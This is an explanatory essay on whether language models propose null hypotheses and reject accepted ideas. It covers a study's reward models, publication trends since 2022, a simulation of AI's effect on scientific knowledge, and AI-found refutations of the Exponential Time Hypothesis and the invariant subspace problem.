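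The reward model also learned very little about null hypotheses, because the models in the survey proposed so few. A laboratory that used it to filter ideas would have no good evidence that it scores null hypotheses fairly.

### Are the trained models better than human reviewers?

No judge should be expected to be right 100% of the time, because people disagree. Bao and colleagues therefore estimated how often human reviewers agree, using 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences. They took pairs of papers that had received different scores from their respective Reviewer 1s and checked how often the Reviewer 2 scores put the two papers in the same order. This happened 61.0% of the time, and they conclude that their reward models exceed that rate.

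Five of the 24 figures in the table above are below 61%, including the general model's 57% for feasibility in biology. Deep Research's direct choices match the benchmark on novelty and probability, so by this standard an untrained judge is about as good as a human reviewer.

The benchmark is too easy to beat, because each comparison can involve four different reviewers. If one paper's Reviewer 1 is harsh and the other's is lenient, their scores may rank the papers wrongly even if both would have agreed on which was better. The reward model only had to predict one scientist's ranking, so differences in harshness did not affect it. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that people could reach higher agreement than 61%.

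The reviewers read whole papers, usually with results, and gave overall scores, whereas the reward model judged hypotheses of a few sentences on three separate qualities. Most of the conferences are in computing, such as the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), while most of the survey's papers are in biology and medicine. A fairer benchmark would be how often two scientists from the same field agreed when rating the same five hypotheses.

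### Learning from citations and journals

Surveys of scientists are slow and expensive, so other researchers have trained judges on existing records, such as citations. Tong and colleagues collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had significantly more citations, and trained models to identify that paper from the titles and abstracts.

Tong and colleagues' best model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well without this training, at 81.6%. The trained model did as well on papers from 2025, which postdate its training data. It also picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5% of 611 pairs of ICLR submissions. Some of the reviews behind Bao and colleagues' 61% come from the same conference. Tong and colleagues' pairs were probably easier to tell apart, but their result suggests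 that peer review is more predictable than the benchmark implies.

This doesn't mean their model judges hypotheses better than Bao and colleagues' model does. An abstract usually reports what the researchers found, and predicting how many citations a finished paper will get is easier than predicting what one scientist thinks of an untested idea.

Tong and colleagues also used one of their judges to train a model that proposes ideas. In comparisons judged by three language models, its ideas beat those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. Since such judges can favor ideas that experts don't, this is weak evidence that the ideas improved.

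Gong and colleagues argue that citations are a poor guide because they depend on the journal and the authors' networks, and reviewers can't see them when deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. They trained their models on journal tiers instead. In management, the best model placed 59.2% of pitches in the right tier. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members were right 36.2% of the time individually and 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties. Across the eight fields, the best model in each recognized 69% of the pitches that belonged in the lowest tier.

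The editors rarely agreed on a pitch's exact tier, but they agreed moderately on which pitches were better, so their low score doesn't show that they are bad judges of ideas. The trained models had seen thousands of examples from the different tiers, so they may have learned what the journals tend to publish as well as how to judge ideas.

A model trained on such records learns to reject ideas only in a limited sense. Even Gong and colleagues' lowest tier consists of articles that some journal accepted, so their training data included no ideas that every journal had turned down. Most null results also go unpublished, so a judge trained on published articles could learn to rate an idea lower because it predicts no effect.

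## What changed in published science after 2022

If models propose few absences and scientists prefer familiar ideas, heavy use of AI could change what scientists publish. Bao and colleagues looked for such a change in all 38,863,847 medicine and social science papers from 2010 to 2025 in OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works. They picked these two fields because medical scientists had been the most willing to pursue AI-generated hypotheses in the survey and social scientists the least.

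### Abstracts without a null statement

The team ran every sentence of the papers' abstracts through the classifier it had used to count null hypotheses, this time looking for null statements, which say that there is no effect, relationship or difference. It called a paper "all-significant" if its abstract had none. On average, 74% of medical papers and 77% of social science papers were all-significant. The share had been falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, perhaps because of reforms such as preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before they collect data. It then rose sharply in both fields, especially in medicine, which overtook social science.

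The label "all-significant" is too broad, since a literature review or a description of a new method may contain neither a null statement nor a significant result. Bao and colleagues note that their averages match the 77% for political science in Briggs and colleagues' data. But Briggs and colleagues counted only articles that used statistics, so the match may be a coincidence.

A null statement can be a prediction or a finding. One abstract that Bao and colleagues reproduce reports the finding that there is no evidence of a tipping point at which violent video games lead to aggression. Another states the hypothesis that men and women are alike on most psychological traits. The team did not try to separate predictions from findings because the wording often doesn't show which it is.

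About a quarter of abstracts contain a null statement, but only around 1% of papers start from a null hypothesis, which weakens the connection to the models' hypotheses. Even if AI had eliminated every null hypothesis in both fields, and each would otherwise have produced the only null statement in its abstract, the all-significant share would have risen by only about one percentage point. Most of any larger rise must come from missing findings or from something other than AI.

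### Whether AI caused the rise

The main evidence for a link is that medicine has more research involving AI and also had the larger rise. But this compares only two fields, which differ in many other ways. Medicine, for example, had just been through a pandemic that changed what its researchers studied. The team identified research involving AI from titles and abstracts, which would miss scientists who asked ChatGPT for a hypothesis without mentioning it. Medicine's lead also began before language models were in wide use.

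If the rise began within months of ChatGPT's release, AI-suggested hypotheses probably did not start it, though AI-assisted writing could have. A hypothesis that someone got from ChatGPT in early 2023 still had to go through data collection, writing and peer review, a process that often takes more than a year in medicine.

Bao and colleagues suggest that null statements could also become rarer because AI steers researchers toward questions with a lot of data. A study of half a million patient records can detect differences that a study of fifty patients would miss, so it yields fewer non-significant results. Null statements would then decline even if no one hid a result or avoided a null hypothesis.

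Some of the trend may also come from abstracts missing from the database. According to *OpenAlex* (2025), 40% of its records have no abstract, partly because some publishers don't share theirs. Augustyn (2023), in *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?*, reported that abstracts had disappeared for most papers in Springer Nature's journals, including papers that had them in earlier versions. An OpenAlex developer confirmed that the database had removed many. *More open abstracts?* (2024) describes what looks like a similar removal of abstracts from Elsevier's closed-access articles in November 2024.

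Bao and colleagues do not say whether they excluded papers without abstracts, which would otherwise count as having no null statements. Suppose 70% of papers with abstracts have no null statement, and the share of papers without abstracts grows from 10% to 20%. If the team included the papers without abstracts, the all-significant share would rise from 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 73% to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 76%, even though abstracts reported null results as often as before.

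This may not explain much. The removals affected both old and new papers, so they would not necessarily produce a jump after 2022. The gap may also be small in medicine, where the rise was larger. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) reports that OpenAlex returned an abstract for 99.4% of a sample of 4,000 biomedical papers. Still, it would be easy to repeat the count using only papers with abstracts and a fixed set of journals. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) uses a fixed set of 229 journals that published at least twenty articles every year.

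Abstract length also matters, because a single null statement removes a paper from the all-significant group. If each sentence has an independent 4% chance of being a null statement, 72% of eight-sentence abstracts will have none (0.96⁸), compared with 75% of seven-sentence ones. Shortening abstracts by one sentence could therefore raise the all-significant share by three percentage points.

### The polishing control

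Many scientists use language models to improve their prose, and the models might drop or soften null statements. To test this, Bao and colleagues took 100,000 abstracts from 2019, before commercial language models were available, and had Claude Opus 5.5 polish them without changing the content. The rate of null statements stayed the same.

This is useful evidence that light editing isn't responsible. It also addresses the worry that the classifier might miss null statements that a model had rephrased. But the abstracts came from arXiv, a preprint site where medicine and social science are poorly represented. Most papers there are in computing and mathematics, and papers that prove theorems rarely have null results to report.

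The instruction was also about as safe as possible. A hurried researcher is more likely to paste in the results and ask for a 200-word abstract, which forces the model to choose what to leave out. The models available in 2023 may also have followed instructions less faithfully than Opus 5.5. A better control would be to have models write abstracts from the results sections of medical papers from 2019, then compare them with the originals.

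### The center and radius of a field

The team also measured whether each field was moving or shrinking. They turned every paper's title and abstract into an embedding with SPECTER2. For the *n* papers that a field published in year *t*, the center *c* and radius *r* are

$$c_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert p_i - c_t \rVert$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of paper *i*. The center is the average position of the papers, and the radius is their average distance from it. Center drift is the distance between a year's center and the center in 2010. The team also divided each year's radius by the previous year's, so a result below 1 means that the field contracted.

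Suppose a field publishes four papers in 2010, at (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). The center is (2, 2) and the radius is about 2.8. If a later year's papers are at (3, 2), (5, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 4), the center has moved to (4, 3), a drift of about 2.2, and the radius has halved to 1.4.

The centers of both fields moved away from their 2010 positions faster after 2022, especially in medicine. Medicine's radius, a measure of its spread, briefly grew and then shrank. The paper's abstract says that spread contracted without naming a field, but the results report a contraction only for medicine.

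The radius can shrink even if no unusual research has disappeared. If 1,000 papers lie an average of 10 units from the center and AI helps scientists write another 500 that average 8, the radius falls to 9.3 (assuming the center stays put). The original papers are all still there, but they make up a smaller share of the total.

The radius could also shrink because papers are worded more alike. Embeddings partly reflect wording, and thousands of authors who polish their abstracts with the same few models may phrase them similarly. The team could check this by computing the radius of the 100,000 arXiv abstracts before and after polishing.

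### Other evidence that AI narrows science

Bao and colleagues based these measures on *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. James Evans is a senior author of both papers, so they are not fully independent. Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and classified 0.75% of them as using AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

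To compare breadth, the team repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field and measured the distance from each group's center to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. Papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working on similar problems without building on each other's work.

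The equal samples avoid the dilution problem, because adding ordinary papers to the literature doesn't change the sample size. But papers that share a method share vocabulary, so a group that all used brain scans, or all used questionnaires, would probably be less varied than a random group of the same size. Comparing AI with other widely used methods would show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI.

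Most of these papers also have little to do with asking a model for ideas. Common AI methods in the sample include support vector machines and neural networks for analyzing images, which long predate ChatGPT. Hao and colleagues describe their results for the period since 2023 as preliminary. They also found that AI use was concentrated in areas with abundant data, which supports the suggestion that AI draws scientists toward those areas.

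Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, come closer to testing the effect of language models. They searched the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints for statistical signs of AI writing and treated an author's first preprint with those signs as the point when the author adopted AI. They compared adopters with similar authors who hadn't adopted it. Adoption was associated with 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more on the biology site bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities.

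Scientists who adopted AI were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months younger and slightly less cited. If AI narrowed what scientists read, they should instead have cited the same famous papers more often. After Microsoft added an AI chat tool to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing also read more varied documents compared with those who came from Google. Bao and colleagues cite this paper as part of their evidence that AI-associated science is contracting, but its findings on reading and citation suggest the opposite.

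The effects on citations are small, and Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. An author who writes more preprints is more likely to trigger the detector at least once, which could make adopters look more productive than they are. Broader reading also doesn't guarantee broader research. If a model recommends the same obscure book to a thousand scientists, each of them reads more widely, but the range of books they read as a group grows by only one.

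Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested AI-generated ideas directly. They gave AI systems sets of five related papers and asked for new research ideas, collecting 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. The systems paired five language models with five methods of generating ideas, ranging from a single prompt to a tournament between competing hypotheses. Every method included an instruction to be novel, and all except the single prompt let the model search for more papers.

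| Average | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were more alike than human papers and closer to their starting papers, with distance measured as 1 minus cosine similarity. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range of the five models, at 0.518, which suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily produce a wider range of ideas. Only 10.5% of the ideas included a research question that was absent from the starting papers, whereas 90.4% included a new method.

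The comparison in the second row is harsh on the AI systems, which had to build on all five starting papers, while the human papers only had to cite at least one. A scientist may cite a paper in passing while working on something quite different. The first row has a similar problem, because an idea that combines five papers will tend to fall somewhere between them.

The system's design made a large difference to one of these measures. Ideas from the single prompt were 0.144 closer to the starting papers than human work was. For Agent Laboratory, in which several AI agents discuss a proposal and are told to make it very different, the gap was only 0.027. But Agent Laboratory's ideas were the most similar to one another. The instruction apparently moved the ideas further from the starting papers, but in similar directions.

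### How ideas can vary while fields narrow

In Bao and colleagues' experiment, reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as human authors', as far as the small sample could show. The field can still be narrowing, because people supplied the puzzles in that experiment, and varied puzzles tend to lead to varied answers. Tang and Yang's systems could choose their own questions but mostly kept the ones they already had. A field could therefore narrow if scientists let AI choose the questions as well as propose the answers.

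Bao and colleagues propose instead that scientists do the narrowing when they choose among the models' suggestions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 sleep laboratories five hypotheses about coffee. Every laboratory gets the hypothesis that regular drinkers develop a tolerance, plus four that no other laboratory gets. The model has proposed 401 distinct hypotheses, but the field tests only one if every laboratory picks tolerance because it seems most likely to be true.

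Timing may also explain part of the difference. Reasoning models became widely available only in late 2024 and 2025, so most papers from 2023 and 2024 that drew on a language model must have used a non-reasoning one. Those models did converge on similar hypotheses.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) suggests that AI may make scientists more efficient at exploring close to what they already know while discouraging them from looking further away. It concludes that theory alone can't settle the net effect on creativity.

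### A simulation of science with more AI

In Bao and colleagues' simulation, a field studies many questions, each with a true effect that is usually small. For each question, it averages the results of *n* studies, and the expected squared error of that average is

$$\text{error} = B^2 + \sigma^2\rho + \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

Here σ is the typical random error of one study, which the team sets to 1. The correlation ρ is the share of that error's variance that the studies have in common, and *B* is a bias that affects them all. If every sleep laboratory uses a tracker that registers sleep ten minutes late, more studies won't correct the mistake. Only the last term shrinks as *n* grows. Net knowledge is 1 minus the average error over all questions.

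Moving from no AI to full AI use raises the number of studies per question from 3 to 30, but it also raises the correlation from 0.01 to 0.20. The number of independent studies that would be equally informative (leaving bias aside) is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{30}{1 + 29 \times 0.20} \approx 4.4$$

The original three studies are equivalent to about 2.9 independent studies, so ten times as many studies provide only one and a half times as much independent evidence. With a correlation of 0.20, even a million studies would be equivalent to no more than five independent ones.

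The other main harm comes from hidden null results, the simulation's version of the file drawer problem. It treats any estimate below zero as null and hides a share *s* of these. When the true effect is zero, half of all estimates fall below zero, and hiding some of them shifts the average of the rest upward by

$$\frac{0.40\,s}{1-0.5\,s}$$

in units of σ. The team assumes that people hide 75% of null results and that full AI use raises this to 85%. The formula gives a shift of 0.48 for people and 0.59 for AI. Large effects hardly change, because few estimates of them fall below zero. At 85%, a true effect of 2 shifts by only 0.05.

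Bao and colleagues write that setting the threshold at zero loses no generality, because changing the threshold is equivalent to moving the true effects. This holds for the formula, but the simulation keeps the true effects fixed. With a conventional one-sided 5% significance test, the shift for a zero effect would be 0.27 at the human rate and 0.46 at the AI rate, a much wider gap than with the threshold at zero.

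At full AI use, net knowledge in the simulation falls from 0.76 when no null results are hidden to 0.56 when the simulation hides them. Both numbers are for full AI use, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of replacing people with AI. People in the same simulation are far from reporting all their null results.

Using other values in the formulas gives a fairer comparison. The table assumes that the shared blind spot, the part of *B* that doesn't come from hidden results, is zero without AI and 0.10 at full use.

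| Scenario | Null results hidden | Net knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | about 0.57 |
| Full AI use | none | 0.76 |
| Full AI use | 75% | about 0.61 |
| Full AI use | 85% | 0.56 |

Science without AI and science with full AI use are therefore almost equal. Only about 0.05 of the 0.20 drop comes from additional results that go unpublished because of AI, and the rest comes from results that people were already leaving unpublished.

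In the simulation, net knowledge is highest with a mixture of people and AI. If every parameter moves in a straight line between its two values, net knowledge is about 0.69 at the halfway point. The first extra studies remove a lot of random error, but each further study helps less while the harms keep growing. Mature fields reach the best mixture at a lower level of AI use because they already have many studies.

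None of the parameters come from measurements, and the assumption about null results could be wrong in direction as well as size. AI makes writing faster, so researchers could publish more of their null results. If full AI use reduced the unpublished share to 50%, the same formulas would give net knowledge of about 0.70, compared with 0.57 for science without AI.

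## Whether AI can reject accepted ideas

Bao and colleagues' simulation assumes that full use of AI gives a field shared blind spots. Better models might remove them, unless something about how language models work makes them permanent. The study doesn't show which is the case, because it measured what models propose by default rather than what they can propose. Several writers go further and argue that current language models cannot break with what they have learned.

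### From experience to axioms

Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, bases his argument on three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Suppose the rule is that evening coffee delays sleep. Deduction applies the rule to a case. If Ana drank coffee at nine, she will fall asleep late. Induction derives the rule from many cases and their results. Abduction looks for an explanation of a result. If Ana is still awake at two, perhaps she drank coffee. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that Zahavy accepts that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing symptoms, but denies that they can invent one that nobody has yet put into words.

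Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, uses the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory fitted the data extremely well. Astronomers knew of one anomaly, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which they attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein instead imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in an elevator accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this axiom by simulating a bodily experience, and that a model trained on text cannot do this.

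Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. It might even catch the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, he and Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but wrongly concluded that they didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. To supply the missing step, Zahavy proposes world models, which are simulated environments where an AI could act, for instance by cutting the elevator's cable to see what happens.

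General relativity is a very demanding test, however. Almost all physicists in 1907 missed the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, even though they had bodies as Einstein did. The astronomers who proposed an extra planet to save Newton's theory did what Zahavy expects a machine to do. A model's failure to match Einstein therefore doesn't distinguish it from people. It is also unclear whether bodily experience was necessary, since the elevator thought experiment can be described in a sentence, and a model could write thousands of variations on it. Testing a model trained only on text from before 1907 would be fairer, if enough such text exists to train a capable model.

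Most null hypotheses don't need new axioms. For example, "An evening cup makes no difference to how soon regular drinkers fall asleep" uses only ideas already in the question. Zahavy may be right that no language model would have invented general relativity, but that wouldn't explain why the models in the study so rarely proposed ordinary null hypotheses like this one.

### What a scientific community knows

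The sociologist Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, argues that human intelligence is a property of groups rather than individual brains. In the 1980s, people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins objects that BACON worked from data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide what to look for and what counted as a result.

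Collins thinks computers do well when people have already agreed on the objects and the rules, as in chess, Go, mathematical problems and protein folding. At the frontier of a science, researchers still have to agree on what they are looking at, and they invent new language to describe it. They learn to do this by immersion in the group. A language model learns from the text these groups produce, so it can nearly pass for a member without taking part in the group's work.

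This barrier need not be permanent. Collins's condition is involvement with practicing scientists, and models already have a little of that, since academics bring them unfinished questions every day. Membership in the group would also require those conversations to change what the model knows and the model's suggestions to change how the group talks, which mostly doesn't happen now. Developers could build systems that work this way, although nobody knows whether that would be enough.

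A null hypothesis doesn't require new language, but Collins's argument is still relevant to the study because members of a scientific community hear about unpublished failed experiments.

Access to scientists' records might serve an AI as well as membership in their community. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 experiment in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine learning model on unpublished failed chemical syntheses. The conditions the model selected for making new vanadium selenite compounds worked better than the ones experienced chemists chose. The model learned from the chemists' failures without taking part in their conversations, but it used those failures to predict what would succeed, which is a different task from doubting an accepted effect.

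### Prediction and curiosity

Bao and Evans, who co-wrote the study, have argued that models are built to predict and lack curiosity. A curious scientist looks for results that don't fit, but there is no obvious reason a system that has learned only to predict text would do the same.

But developers can reward a system for other things. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a formal version of curiosity that rewards a system according to how quickly its observations become simpler to describe. The system would earn little reward from data it already understands or from pure noise. Zahavy objects that Einstein had hardly any puzzling data to simplify. The objection is fair for general relativity, but many fields have plenty of results that don't fit accepted theories.

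A scientist who suspects that an effect isn't real can also supply the curiosity by asking a model for reasons to doubt it, and the model needs no motive of its own to answer. This doesn't help with effects the scientist has never thought to doubt, where a model's independent suggestion would be most useful.

People set the objectives that current AI systems pursue, and the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, asks what objective could have led a system to discover calculus or evolution. He argues that human beings can notice that a problem confines them and question its assumptions. But nobody can write down the objective that led Newton to calculus either, and our inability to specify such an objective in advance doesn't show that a machine with a broader one could never make the discovery.

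### Ideas without a test

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, made a narrower argument in a talk that circulated in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he divides discovery into producing different ideas, testing them and keeping the ones that work. He argues that a purely generative model produces different ideas but can't tell which are good, so a valuable new idea "flickers away and is lost."

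Sutton exempts systems that can test their results. AlphaGo could learn from whether it won its games, and a computer can check AlphaProof's mathematical proofs. He also exempts Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on a language model. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026), an unsigned commentary, replies that this last example undermines any general verdict on language models. If Claude Code can make discoveries, a language model can be part of a system that does. Sutton's argument is therefore that a model needs a test, which is compatible with the model producing the ideas.

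According to an online discussion of the talk, rewarding a model for correct answers may mostly make it better at finding answers that it already gave occasionally. The reward can make a right answer common if the model already gives it once in a hundred attempts, but a model that never gives the right answer never receives the reward.

Null hypotheses seem to be an easier case. In the study, OpenAI's o3-mini almost never proposed one without being asked but wrote them when the team asked, so rewards could probably make them common. Choosing which ones to reward is harder. A model rewarded for every null hypothesis would soon propose trivial ones, such as that the color of a mug has no effect on sleep. Rewarding only the good ones requires a judge that can recognize them, and the automated judges in the study agreed poorly with scientists and rarely gave low scores. What Bao and colleagues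 measured is thus closer to the evaluation step that Sutton says is missing than to the lack of a body or a community.

Adding other models to criticize a model's ideas may not solve this. Bisht and colleagues cite work by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success on scientific tasks, compared with 1.5% for the tools and procedures around it. A critic can reorder the ideas a model has produced, but it can't choose the idea that something is absent if the model hasn't proposed it.

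### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that computer scientists had widely believed for years. It concerns a type of puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of *n* switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> settings, so checking them all for 100 switches would take about 10<sup>30</sup> attempts.

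Better methods need fewer steps, but the number still grows exponentially with *n*. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized that this is unavoidable. For some constant *c* greater than zero, every method would need at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps on the hardest puzzles. Siggy (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis in puzzles*, offers the admittedly inexact version that some puzzles require brute force.

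The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Leaving aside a much smaller factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes

$$2^{O\left(n\,\frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)}$$

steps, where the *O* hides a constant multiplier. The fraction next to *n* plays the part of *c*, and it shrinks toward zero as the puzzles grow. Whatever constant someone proposes, the algorithm eventually beats it, so the hypothesis is false.

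The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the hidden constant, the fraction is still 8/16 = 0.5 when *n* is 2<sup>256</sup>, a number with 78 digits. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind the main result tries every setting whenever the puzzle has fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> switches and conditions. No computer could store a puzzle that large, so the discovery has no direct practical use.

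It matters because researchers had built on the hypothesis. They had shown, for example, that if it was true, finding the largest group of people who all know one another must take time exponential in the number of people. Such conclusions have lost their support, though Fortnow notes that they may still be true. The algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

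About two years before AI systems overturned the hypothesis, Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch wrote down why he believed it, and he later published the note in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had looked for a fast algorithm without finding one, and beyond that he had only his opinion. The accepted idea was therefore itself a claim that no such algorithm existed, supported mainly by failed searches. The AI systems found one, which in the study's terms is closer to proposing an unexpected effect than to proposing a null hypothesis.

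Gasarch reports two similar results from Anthropic. One is about deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A known method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, and researchers widely believed the exponent could not be lower than 2. Anthropic reduced it to 1.9992. This saves only about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, ignoring constants, but it refutes the conjecture. The other result lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. Gasarch suggests 1.5 and 2.5 as new conjectured lower limits for the two exponents, and jokes that the first will hold until an AI gets slightly below it.

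Both companies also produced versions of their 3-SAT proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement as typed, so people still have to check that the statement is the right one. Szeider checked the statement in OpenAI's proof and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another simplification a month later. OpenAI also arranged for Ryan Williams to study its proof, along with Impagliazzo and Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis.

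According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The model did almost all of the mathematical work, but people had posed the question 27 years earlier and spent much of the time since showing why the answer mattered.

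### An operator with no invariant subspace

The second case is closer to a null result. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a counterexample, found by an internal model, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule for moving the points of a space that preserves addition and scaling, such as the rotation of a globe. Points on the globe's axis stay on the axis, and points in the plane of the equator stay in that plane, so the axis and the plane are invariant subspaces of the rotation.

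Mathematicians had asked whether something similar always happens in a Hilbert space, a setting for geometry that can have infinitely many dimensions. Specifically, they asked whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. An operator is bounded if there is a limit to how much it can stretch anything. The answer is yes for complex spaces with a finite number of dimensions, provided there are at least two.

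Anthropic's model Claude constructed an operator that has no nontrivial invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that the company's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The five-page paper containing the argument names Claude as its author.

This result establishes an absence, but it did not overturn a settled belief. The problem was open, and mathematicians had reasons to take a negative answer seriously. Decades earlier, Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces.

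### Settling a question and choosing to doubt

These cases refute any general claim that AI can't negate. They also make the study's June title hard to defend, at least if mathematics counts as a science. The December title is still defensible because it describes how often models negate, and because the study tested older models on empirical fields and excluded mathematics.

Zahavy and Collins had both allowed for successes of this kind. Zahavy treats proof as deduction, and Collins includes mathematical problems among the closed domains where computers do well. But calling the achievement deduction understates it, because a computer can verify an algorithm or a counterexample only after something has thought of it, which generations of experts had not done.

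The larger difference from the study is that stating a mathematical conjecture also specifies its negation. A model that gets stuck trying to prove that every operator has an invariant subspace can try to build an operator without one. The study's puzzles are more open. A model asked how the political mix of someone's social media feed relates to their feelings about the opposing party can propose many effects, and the question doesn't suggest that there might be none. People had also already chosen the mathematical problems as worth attacking, whereas a model that proposes a null hypothesis unprompted has to decide for itself which expected effect to doubt.

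Klainerman would ask for still more, arguing that AI proofs, even of famous conjectures, do not establish an ability to create new concepts and theories. Klainerman contrasts Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five or higher, with Évariste Galois, who explained why through the symmetries of the solutions. Galois's theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof. Klainerman may be right, but Abel's theorem is a negation, and an AI that matched Abel would already be doing more than the study says models can do. Abel, too, was answering a question that other people had posed.

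Tests in mathematics are also unusually quick. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof assistant either verifies a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. In materials science, calculating whether a compound is stable can take hours and gives only an indirect answer. Trying to make the compound can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result.

This difference makes a low success rate much more costly in the laboratory. Suppose that one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is

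$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

Testing 300 attempts would take under an hour with a proof checker that needed ten seconds for each, but 25 years in a laboratory that needed a month for each. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. If the gap keeps growing, successes in mathematics will become a worse guide to what models can do in medicine or social science.

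The absence of something is particularly hard to confirm outside mathematics. A single operator without an invariant subspace permanently settles whether every operator has one, but no single trial could settle whether coffee affects sleep.

Some evidence suggests that models are worse at rejecting ideas in settings that resemble empirical science. Bisht and colleagues cite Ding and Li (2025), who had language models make discoveries in simulated settings. The models could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have led them to abandon an earlier hypothesis. This task is closer to the study's subject than proving a theorem is, because nobody had told the models which idea to question. However, the settings were still simulated, and the models are older than the ones that produced the proofs.

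Bisht and colleagues suspect that a model would have dismissed what Dan Shechtman saw in 1982, a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that accepted theory ruled out for periodic crystals. The material was a quasicrystal, which is ordered without repeating periodically, and Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 29 years after the observation. But many of his colleagues were hostile to the finding for years, so the example also shows that people can handle anomalies badly. Researchers could test models directly by mixing real anomalies, discovered after a model's training ended, with ordinary instrument errors, and counting how often its answers question the theory and how often they question the instrument. A good scientist has to do both, since most strange measurements are mistakes.

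Most of the successes in natural science that Bisht and colleagues describe are positive proposals. AI systems have suggested a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, and generated millions of candidate crystal structures. In both cases, people specified the problem and defined success. These results are useful, but they don't test whether an AI can recognize that an accepted effect doesn't exist or that an accepted mechanism is wrong.

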